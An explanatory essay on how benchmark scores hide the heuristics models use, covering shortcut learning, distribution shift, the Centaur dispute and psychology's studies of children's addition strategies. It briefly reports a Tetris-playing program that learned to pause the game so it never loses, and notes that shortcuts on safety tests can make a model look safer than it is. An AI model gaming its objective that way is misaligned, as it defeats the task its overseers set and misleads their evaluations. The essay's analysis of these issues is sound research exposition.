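# Whether benchmark scores reveal the heuristics a model uses, and how those heuristics fail when the inputs change

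## What are benchmarks, heuristics and distribution shift?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

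The short distance is a plausible cue, and for most errands it points to the right answer. Other models made the same mistake as those four assistants, and so did some people. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that 42 of 53 models said "walk" on a single run, as did 28.5% of 10,000 people.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what AI models can do and compare them. A model here is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known benchmark for recognising objects. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

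A benchmark's intended rule is the method or ability its designers want to test. For ImageNet it is recognising the object in the picture, and for the car-wash question it is something like working out what the errand requires. A heuristic is a rule that uses only part of the relevant information and gives the right answer in many cases but not all. "Walk if it is close" is a sensible heuristic.

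A shortcut is a heuristic that scores well on a benchmark because of a regularity in the items, without applying the intended rule. Whether a heuristic counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the test. "Walk if it is close, otherwise drive" would be a shortcut on a set of travel questions in which no nearby errand needed the car, because it would earn full marks there. Similarly, a pupil who memorizes a chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam can outscore a classmate who understood it.

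The heuristic and the intended rule give different answers to the car-wash question, so a wrong answer strongly suggests that the model used the heuristic. We learn less from a right answer because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model that treats driving as the safe reply to every walk-or-drive question would also pass.

Shortcuts usually rely on a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in one set of data but does not determine it. In the standard machine-learning example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a program can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

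### How training produces shortcuts

The cow example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the idea its best-known general statement. Researchers had long described such failures under separate names, such as "dataset bias". Geirhos and colleagues argued that many of these failures were instances of one problem, and illustrated it with a toy experiment.

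Researchers trained a small neural network (a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network did very well on new pictures that kept the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to use position.

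The network could not have learned from the training pictures that it was meant to use shape, and the experimenters could not have found out which rule it had learned by testing it on more pictures of the same sort. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that its items come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses items from a different source. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails the out-of-distribution one.

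Training settles on such rules because it reinforces any feature that helps to predict the answer, whether or not that feature is the reason for the answer. For each example, the network produces an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the known answer, and an optimiser slightly changes the connections in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over a great many repetitions, this process can reinforce the grass in a picture as much as the cow. Once one feature gets nearly every training example right, there is little error left to push the network towards another. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning when they have found a simple predictor.

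That leaves open which feature a model relies on when several predict the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties that earlier work had tended to conflate. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial data with two features and controlled both properties. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other feature was no more reliable, but they made it stronger in the input, in one set of runs 64 times as strong.

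When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. If the gap in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Similarly, a standard image network shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied more on the larger object, although the smaller one was more predictive. This goes beyond the cow example because a network with this bias does worse than the best possible rule even on data from the same source as its training set, so the preference cannot be just a sensible response to the training statistics. The bias was small in linear models and larger in deeper networks.

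The heuristic a network relies on can also change during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked a network as it trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green in which colour is correlated with the correct label. The network learned to use colour quickly, and the digit itself became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches (fewer training examples averaged for each update) weakened it. Their mathematical explanation makes the strong assumption that the network contains separate parts for the two features, but the measurements do not depend on it.

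These results qualify the 2020 conclusion by Geirhos and colleagues that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". That is too strong if a network can start with the colour and move on to the digit. It also risks being circular, since one can call whatever a network learned "easy" after the fact. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by fixing how available each feature is before training begins. It is safer to say that easily extracted features have an early advantage, and that the data, the network's design and the details of training determine how long it lasts.

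Most of this evidence comes from small networks and simple pictures, but models trained on language or on rewards can also learn unintended heuristics. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not", and how a program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. The likely explanation for the car wash case is that text about short distances mostly recommends walking, though this is a guess about the training data.

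### Two kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut does no visible harm while the inputs stay the same, but it can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers trained or tested a model on and those it receives later. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift as a difference between the two settings in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and right answers Y. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the difference can arise in the inputs, P(X), or in how the right answers depend on them, P(Y | X).

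One kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, a developer might train a model on posts from one social media platform and run it on another, or train it on photographs of chairs and run it on paintings of chairs.

The link between inputs and answers can also change. In the strict form of this change, called concept shift, the same input gets a different right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world news, where an article's correct label depends on where the newspaper is. Most benchmark questions have the same right answer everywhere. The answer to the car-wash question, for example, is "drive" in every town. But the correlation between a single feature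 of the question and the right answer can change. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift, and it is the kind that matters most for shortcuts.

A little arithmetic shows why. Take a rule that looks at one cue only. Its accuracy is the sum, over the values of the cue, of

P(cue value) × P(the rule's answer is right, given that value).

Suppose a travel benchmark is split evenly between near and far destinations, and that walking is right for 95% of the near ones and driving is right for 99% of the far ones. The rule "walk if near, drive if far" then scores 97%. If near destinations instead make up 90% of the questions, the score only drops to 95.4%. But if the questions come from customers of a garage, and 60% of their nearby errands involve bringing the car, the rule is right on only 40% of near questions. With the original even split, its score drops to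 69.5%.

A change in which inputs are common may barely affect a heuristic's accuracy. A weaker link between the cue and the right answer lowers its accuracy, unless the mix of inputs also shifts in its favour. If the link reverses, the heuristic can do worse than guessing. Suppose colour matched the label in 90% of the training images of Colored MNIST and in 10% of the test images. A rule based only on colour would fall from 90% accuracy to 10%, while random guessing would get 50%.

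The two kinds can overlap. The garage customers' questions have the same right answers as before, but more of them involve errands that used to be exceptions. A change in which inputs are common can therefore break a heuristic. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) contains a clear example. The training pictures show only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test pictures show every combination of these colours and shapes equally often. The correct name for each shape stays the same, but a network that had learned to name the shape from the colour would now be right one time in three.

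There are also limits to measuring the split. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift can't be applied when the new setting contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, because there is no old answer to compare with the new one. They instead compare each new input with similar old ones. People can't always see a shift, either. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a variant whose pictures look virtually the same to people.

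### Three questions to keep apart

Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Three different things had to be true for the program to fail this way, and they are easy to confuse.

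Whether a benchmark permits a shortcut depends on its items. The pneumonia benchmark permitted one because the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia and the scans contained traces of which hospital they came from. Researchers can often detect a shortcut without examining the model of interest, by giving the test to a program that lacks the information the test is supposed to require. For example, they have put questions about a film to a model that never received the film.

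Finding a shortcut in a benchmark does not show that a particular high-scoring model used it, because another model given the same data might not. In the star-and-moon experiment, the network learned to rely on position, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut.

Whether the shortcut causes errors depends on where the model is used next. The token would have kept predicting pneumonia about as well as before at the original hospitals, but it was useless at a new one. Anticipating such errors requires knowledge of where the model will be used, which can't be obtained from the benchmark or the model.

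A hospital that buys a scan reader because of its accuracy is relying on assumptions about what the benchmark measures, which heuristics the model uses and whether they will work on new inputs, usually without having examined those assumptions. Liu and colleagues give malfunctions in self-driving systems and errors in clinical ones as examples of what can happen when models handle a shift badly. Shortcuts can also mislead people who use scores to judge risk. A shortcut on a test of some dangerous skill would make a model look more capable than it is, and a shortcut on a test of safe behaviour would make it look safer than it is.

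A model can perform much worse in use than in testing. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but less than 35% when people presented the cases in conversation. The drop matters for decisions about deployment, but it does not by itself show that the chatbots had relied on a shortcut. People may have left out important symptoms, which would have lowered the accuracy of even a model that followed the intended rule.

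## Why can a score not say which procedure produced it?

A model's accuracy depends only on how many of its answers are right, not on how the model reached them. Two strategies that give the same answer to every item therefore get the same score, and so do two strategies that get the same number of items wrong, even if the items differ.

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice questions, and a heuristic gives the right answer to 950 of them. The other 50 are conflict items, where the heuristic and the intended rule give different answers. One model applies the intended rule but makes random errors on 5% of the questions, whether or not they are conflict items. Another model always follows the heuristic.

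| | Intended rule with 5% slips | Heuristic only |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary items | about 95% | 100% |
| 50 conflict items | about 95% | 0% |
| Whole test | about 95% | 95% |
| New inputs, half of them conflict items | about 95% | 50% |

The general formula is

accuracy = (1 − q)a + qb

where q is the share of conflict items, a is the model's accuracy on the other items and b is its accuracy on the conflict items. The heuristic model has a = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − q, which falls from 95% to 50% as q rises from 0.05 to 0.5. For the model that applies the intended rule, a and b are both 0.95, so the value of q makes no difference.

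Someone who sees only the score has one equation with two unknowns. If conflict items make up 5% of the test (q = 0.05) and the score is 95%, then accuracy on ordinary items (a) must lie between 94.7% and 100%, but accuracy on conflict items (b) could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A higher score would narrow the range. A model that scores 99% on this test has made ten errors. Even if all ten were on conflict items, it got the other 40 of those 50 right, so it cannot have followed this heuristic alone. But q is different for every heuristic, and a test may contain no conflict items for some of them. The original star-and-moon pictures contained none for position, so a model with a perfect score could have used either position or shape.

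The individual answers also contain information that the total leaves out. Anyone who knew which 50 questions were the conflict items could easily tell these two models apart by their answers to them. Psychologists have long chosen test items on which the strategies they want to compare give different answers, but this requires thinking of the heuristic first.

### Shortcuts in real benchmarks

A heuristic that scores 95% might be rare outside invented examples. One way to find out is to test a predictor that plainly lacks the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) did this in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, using 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including tests of causal, moral, legal and spatial reasoning. Their predictors were logistic regression classifiers, which add up weighted features of a text. The features were mostly counts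 of single words and pairs of neighbouring words, plus some measures of readability, so the classifiers couldn't follow an argument or work out a spatial layout.

The researchers fitted the weights on one part of each benchmark and tested them on another. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

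A kappa of 0 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The best classifier scored above 0.2, the usual threshold for a small but detectable agreement, on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It scored above 0.6 on two, a legal task about corporate lobbying and a spatial reasoning task called SpaceNLI. On a two-answer test where guessing gets 50%, that would mean using word counts to get at least 80% of the answers right.

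Some benchmarks do permit shortcuts, but it is harder to establish whether language models use them. Pacchiardi and colleagues divided the test questions into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the two groups. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifier got right, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. The evidence was weaker or absent for models from the other seven companies. As Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge, those questions may just be easier, in which case a model that reasoned properly would also do better on them. A model that does no better on them may still be using some other cue.

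The classifier also learned its weights from labelled questions in the same benchmark. A chatbot could have learned from those questions or similar ones only if they were in its training data, and the study did not investigate whether they were.

Another approach is the partial-input test, in which the model gets an incomplete item, such as questions about a film without the film. Language models often beat chance on multiple-choice items when they see the answer options but not the question. Critics have treated this as a sign of faulty benchmarks, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that it depends on how the model chooses its answer. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer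 that the question was probably about recycling, and answer that question, which requires much of the knowledge the item was meant to test.

To separate the two, the researchers asked three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed the wrong question. In TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, success from the options alone suggested shortcuts in 83% of the items, but the stricter criterion found them in 6%. It found shortcuts in 23% of the items in SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and 31% of those in HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

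The 83% is surely too high, though the 6% may also be an underestimate. A model could pick the odd one out first and then think of a question to fit it. Another model also judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, and the best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked.

Balepur and colleagues also gave ten models the complete items. If the models had been relying on these shortcuts, they would probably have done better on the items that had them. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, they got 73% on the items with a shortcut and 77% on the rest. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the models. Items with shortcuts may be harder in other respects, so this does not settle whether the models rely on them. It is still a good reason not to infer that a model ignores the question just because it can succeed without it.

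### The dispute over Centaur

The same problem underlies a dispute about Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its answer counts as correct if it matches what the participant did, and the intended rule is, roughly, to work out from the task how a person would respond.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Nature*, July 2025), introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained it further on transcripts of 160 experiments containing over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, then tested it on participants whose data they had held back. They measured negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama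 without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.

Centaur also kept its lead when the experiments changed. The training data included a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets. It also predicted choices well in a gambling task with three options, though none of the gambling tasks in its training data had exactly three. It beat plain Llama on a test of logical reasoning, a domain that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. These results make it unlikely that Centaur had only memorized its training data, but they don't show which parts of the text it was using.

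In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that Centaur relied on the sequence of earlier choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit these habits without information about what the choice involves. In some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

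Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and altered the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

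The deletions support that conclusion better than the instruction to output J does. Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what participants did, and the altered transcripts still showed participants pressing other keys. A person asked to guess those participants' next choices would also be right to ignore the instruction. Centaur also did best with the original text on all four tasks, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the UK's Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critique had not refuted the wider research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

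The most thorough test so far, in Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), partly answers the critics. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed one kind of information after another in 27 experiments. They then measured the share of each model's advantage over chance that remained, where 1 means the model kept all of it and 0 means it performed at chance.

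| What the model received | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to a minimum, with stimuli and feedback made vague ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Little besides the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But performance fell below chance when the details of the stimuli and feedback were removed, which should not have happened if the models relied only on earlier choices and the layout of the text. Xie and Zhu's finding that models can succeed with choices alone held in the two sequential tasks they had used, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

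However, none of these models was Centaur. Their scores also fell below chance, while a good predictor that only lacked information should score at chance, so part of the drop probably came from the strangeness of the altered text. Partial-input tests generally have this weakness, since a model may fail on an incomplete question because it needed the missing part or because it has never seen anything like what remains.

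Oh and Gobet therefore added a test that changed only the order of the information. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the trials are independent, so shuffling the earlier ones should not affect the next prediction. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer, so shuffling should affect the prediction. The trained models did as expected in both. On the present evidence, models of this type use the content of most tasks and rely heavily on past choices in a few. An average score over all the experiments would be much the same whichever of the two they relied on.

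### Can behaviour ever identify a procedure?

Some critics of Centaur would not be satisfied by any such test. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of cognition and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, so its predictions, however good, are not a theory of how people think. This objection raises the older question of whether behaviour can ever reveal the procedure that produced it.

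In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements about objects and their relations. Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behavioural experiments could not settle the question. A theory's predictions depend on both the representation and the processes that operate on it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

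The proof is short. Suppose that a mind encodes a stimulus S with a process E, transforms the result with a process T, and turns that into a response with a process D. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with a different format, and let f be a function that translates every state in the first format into its own distinct state in the second, so that f⁻¹ translates it back. Give the rival these processes:

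- E* = f E
- T* = f T f⁻¹
- D* = D f⁻¹

When the rival runs its three processes in order, it computes D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, which leaves D T E(S), the original response, for every stimulus S. The rival can also match reaction times if its steps are fast enough.

Anderson illustrated this with an experiment in which people see a rotated letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of lines with their lengths and their angles to an axis, and changes the recorded orientation a little at a time. Both theories predict the same answers after the same delays.

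A benchmark can detect a heuristic if it includes inputs on which the heuristic departs from the intended rule. Such inputs exist because a heuristic by definition gets some cases wrong. Anderson's two theories, however, agree on every possible stimulus, so no benchmark could distinguish them. Anderson's argument applies to different ways of carrying out the same rule. Someone who only wants to know which inputs a model will get wrong doesn't need to choose between those, because they go wrong on the same inputs.

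Anderson still thought behavioural evidence could rule out theories. Many theories make different predictions, and even a theory that makes the same predictions as others is "perfectly capable of being tested and proven wrong", in which case the others are wrong too. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, went further and denied that the proof supported Anderson's conclusions at all. One objection was to the assumption that an invertible function links the states of the two theories. If one format discards a detail that the other keeps, the translation can't be reversed, and a task that depends on the detail can distinguish the theories.

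Centaur is an example of such elimination. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found it recalls more digits than people can and responds with superhuman reaction times. A few well-chosen trials were enough to establish that Centaur does not share the human limits on memory, whatever procedure it uses in a memory task.

Any finite set of answers is compatible with infinitely many rules, including one that matches the intended rule on every tested item and differs from it on all others. A test can rule out an alternative rule only if it gives a different answer from the intended rule on at least one item. In practice, researchers find such items by thinking of an alternative rule and working out where it would fail, for instance by editing a question slightly so that the right answer changes.

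*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that every benchmark assumes a theory of the ability it measures, and that researchers who treat a good score as proof of the ability come to define the ability by the score. In this account, developers then build systems to do well on that definition, which makes the definition look sound. Kalaitzidis proposes a standard called discriminative validity. A benchmark fails this standard if a system without the target mechanism can pass the benchmark, or if the benchmark cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism.

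The paper applies this standard to a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously from experience. Their proposed tests include counting the trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and the hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match human results on both through brute-force optimisation, without the continuous feedback from its surroundings that some theories of learning require.

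In the worked example, a model that never applied the intended rule still scored 95%, which supports the first half of the standard. Development may not correct this fault, because raising accuracy on the conflict items from 0% to 100% would add only five points to the score. A developer who chooses between models by their scores therefore has little reason to prefer the one that gets those items right.

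The second half of the standard is too demanding. If Anderson is right, a system with the target mechanism may always have a counterpart that behaves identically but works differently inside, so no behavioural benchmark could identify the mechanism uniquely. It is more reasonable to require a benchmark to rule out the particular shortcuts that someone has reason to suspect. Kalaitzidis also writes that a system with real adaptive ability and one that merely imitates it differ only outside a benchmark's conditions, "which the benchmark cannot reach". That is true of a test with no conflict items, but the invented test above had 50. The paper examines a single proposal and reports no experiments, so it does not establish how often actual systems pass tests in this way.

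Kalaitzidis accepts that behaviour can sometimes be informative. The paper states that autonomous learning can be benchmarked, and it recommends behavioural tests. One test is to interrupt the feedback that a learner is supposed to depend on and measure whether its learning gets worse.

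## What did psychologists learn from right answers reached by inferior methods?

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before anyone tested language models, because people can also reach the same answer by different methods. Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, raised it in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), his commentary on the papers at a symposium of leading experimenters. He praised the papers but doubted that even 300 more as good would add up to a science of the mind.

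Newell described psychologists as playing twenty questions with nature, though he admitted this was a caricature. They would ask, for example, whether people do two mental operations one after the other or both at once, run experiments to find out, and move on to the next question. They rarely settled a question, partly because someone could always think of another way participants might have done the task.

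Newell argued that people program their own behaviour, so the same person can do the same task by radically different methods, depending on their goal, what they already know and small details of the task or the reward. An experimenter who knows the goal, the task and the fixed limits of the human mind can work out which methods are available, but can't predict what the person will do without knowing which method they chose. Newell therefore told experimenters to know the method their subject is using and never to average over methods.

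Averaging over methods produces garbage or, worse, what Newell called "spurious regularity". His classic example was the learning curve. Suppose ten people each go from always wrong to always right in a single step, the first person on trial one, the second on trial two, and so on. Their average score rises smoothly by ten points a trial, although nobody learned gradually. David Klahr narrowly avoided a similar mistake in a paper at the symposium. He had measured how quickly people can tell the number of dots in a small group, and at one stage of the analysis each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When he used only one person's trials without eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

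Newell also complained that most theories listed the mind's operations without specifying what programmers call the control structure, which determines which operation comes next. A theorist who leaves that open can invent a new procedure for every task. Newell wanted psychologists to build models complete enough to perform the task. One example was Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication of problems such as 17 × 638. Dansereau used separate small experiments to measure how long each component step took, instead of choosing whatever values made the model fit the total solution times.

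### How children add

Simple addition became the best-known case of averaging over methods. In *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts* (Suppes and Groen, 1967), 30 first-graders solved 21 problems with sums of 5 or less by pressing a numbered button. The children made so few errors that their accuracy did not reveal how they were adding, so Suppes and Groen analyzed how long they took to answer.

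They imagined that a child has a mental counter. Setting it to a starting number takes a time α, and each increase by one takes a further time β, so the total time is

T = α + βx

where x is the number of increases. For a problem m + n, the child might start from zero and count out both numbers (x = m + n), start from the first number (x = n) or start from the second (x = m). Or the child might always start from the smaller number or always from the larger. For 1 + 4, these five methods take 5, 4, 1, 4 and 1 steps.

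The model that starts from the larger number fitted best, with an α of 3.26 seconds and a β of 0.71. Psychologists call it the min model because the number of steps is the minimum of the two numbers. Teachers did not seem to have taught the method explicitly.

In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, Groen and Parkman (1972) extended the test to problems as large as 5 + 4. Solution times again rose with the smaller number, so they inferred that first-graders count up from the larger one. Later studies found the same pattern in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and in individual children as well as groups.

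Suppes and Groen had been cautious about such inferences. Their equation assumed that every child used the same method, and they warned that this might be false. They also pointed out that a child who looked up answers in a mental table could, with suitable scanning times, produce exactly the same data as one who counted. Anderson later showed that this kind of mimicry is possible in general.

Robert Siegler tested the assumption in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987). He timed children in kindergarten, first grade and second grade, and asked them how they had solved each problem. The times averaged over all trials formed the familiar straight line, but the children reported using five approaches.

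| Reported approach | What a child might do for 3 + 6 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Min strategy | Count "6, 7, 8, 9" | 36% |
| Retrieval | Remember that the answer is 9 | 35% |
| Guessing or no answer | Say any number, or nothing | 14% |
| Counting from one | Count out 3, then 6 more | 8% |
| Decomposition | Work out 4 + 6 = 10 and take away 1 | 7% |

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) reported that the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where children said they had used the min strategy, a better fit than in the data as a whole or in earlier studies. On trials where they reported anything else, it never accounted for as much as 40%. The accepted model described about a third of the trials very well and the rest poorly.

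Most children reported at least three approaches, so analysing each child separately would not have solved the problem. Siegler (2003) noted in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education* that a first-grader might answer the same problem from memory on one occasion and by counting on another, starting either from one or from the larger number. Children also keep using slow and error-prone methods for years after mastering better ones. A child may therefore have no single strategy to identify, and the same could be true of a language model that takes a shortcut on some questions and not on others.

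It is not obvious why a mixture of five approaches should look like one of them. A simplified case helps. Suppose children remember the answer on half the trials, which takes 2 seconds whatever the numbers are. On the other half they count up from the larger number, which takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. If the smaller number is m, the average time is

½ × 2 + ½ × (2 + m) = 2 + m/2

This is a perfect straight line. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that children always count, at half a second per step, when they actually count half the time, at one second per step. The trials with remembered answers make the line flatter but do not bend it. With real children, the mixture also changes from problem to problem. Siegler found that they used the min strategy most when one number was very small and the other much larger. A computer simulation that reproduced this pattern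 counted from one mainly when both numbers were large. Slow counting on these problems would also have raised the average time as the smaller number grew.

Groen and Parkman had themselves used a mixture of memory and counting to explain how adults add. Adults' times rose by only about 20 milliseconds per step, compared with 400 for first-graders, and 20 milliseconds is too fast for ordinary silent counting. They suggested that adults remember the answer on 95% of trials and count at a child's speed on the other 5%, which gives an average of 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds per step. They did not apply this idea to the children, but they had less reason to, since 400 milliseconds per step could be a counting speed.

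### How far can the reports be trusted?

Siegler's conclusion depends on children's reports of their own thinking. Sorting the trials by those reports produced one group that fitted the min model well and others that fitted it badly. Random reports would not have produced this difference, and the children could not easily have faked it.

Children's accounts of their own strategies were not always right. Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed nine four- and five-year-olds who did not yet know the min strategy, giving them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions and filming them. Seven of the children discovered it, but some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. For this reason, researchers often give observed behaviour priority over what children say they did. In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition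 strategy use*, experimenters who saw a child count on their fingers recorded finger counting, even if the child claimed to have just known the answer.

That safeguard does not help when a method leaves no visible sign. After the age of ten, most children report that they remember the answers to small sums. But according to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, practice may by then have turned silent counting into a fast mental scan. Psychologists still disagree about adults. Chen and Campbell (2018) reviewed the evidence and saw no reason to abandon the view that adults remember these answers. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that this review had left out some of the relevant problems. If adults are in fact counting automatically, someone who says "I just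 knew it" may be honestly mistaken about how they got the answer.

Self-reports are most trustworthy when they agree with independent evidence, such as response times or visible counting. A report of retrieving an answer from memory has less support, because fast retrieval and fast counting could feel the same.

### When the method is wrong as well as slow

All the real methods of adding in Siegler's study give the correct sum if the child carries them out correctly. Other methods are wrong but still produce many right answers. Siegler describes how fourth- and fifth-graders compare decimals, most commonly by choosing the number with more digits after the point. These children think 2.357 is larger than 2.86 because they are applying a rule that always works for whole numbers. The rule also works for some decimals, such as 2.86 and 2.3, so these children would get full marks on a test where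 the longer decimal was always larger.

Wrong answers can be very informative here. Brown and Burton (1978) studied subtraction by setting problems on which each faulty rule they suspected would lead to its own particular error. One boy gave these answers:

| Problem | Boy's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 307 − 182 | 285 | 125 |
| 856 − 699 | 157 | 157 |
| 606 − 568 | 168 | 38 |
| 308 − 287 | 181 | 21 |
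| 835 − 217 | 618 | 618 |

The boy could borrow correctly and went wrong only when the top number contained a zero, although his score of two out of five suggests that he couldn't subtract. For 0 − 8, he worked out 8 − 0 and did not reduce the digit to the left. Those two faults in an otherwise correct method explain all five answers. He would have scored 100% on a test with no zeros in the top numbers, and a teacher would have had no reason to check his method.

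### Telling decision strategies apart

Experimenters can draw wrong conclusions about mental processes by combining data from people who use different strategies, or by choosing problems on which the strategies predict the same behaviour. Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, compared analyses with neither fault, one or both, and found that each fault made the conclusions less accurate. In Fific's example of the first fault, some people do long multiplication and others multiply by drawing and counting crossed lines, so their average time would describe a method that nobody uses.

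Researchers who study decisions have systematic ways to avoid both faults. Their usual task is to choose which of two options scores higher on some measure, given a few cues. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants, with cues such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, out of those where it favors one option.

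Take-the-best is a heuristic for choosing between two options. It checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that distinguishes the options and chooses the option that cue favours. A weighted sum gives every cue a weight, adds up the weights for each option and chooses the option with the larger total.

These two strategies usually agree. Take three yes-or-no cues, with invented weights of 4, 3 and 2:

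| Cue | Weight | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts trade fairs | 4 | Yes | No |
| Top football team | 3 | No | Yes |
| University | 2 | No | Yes |

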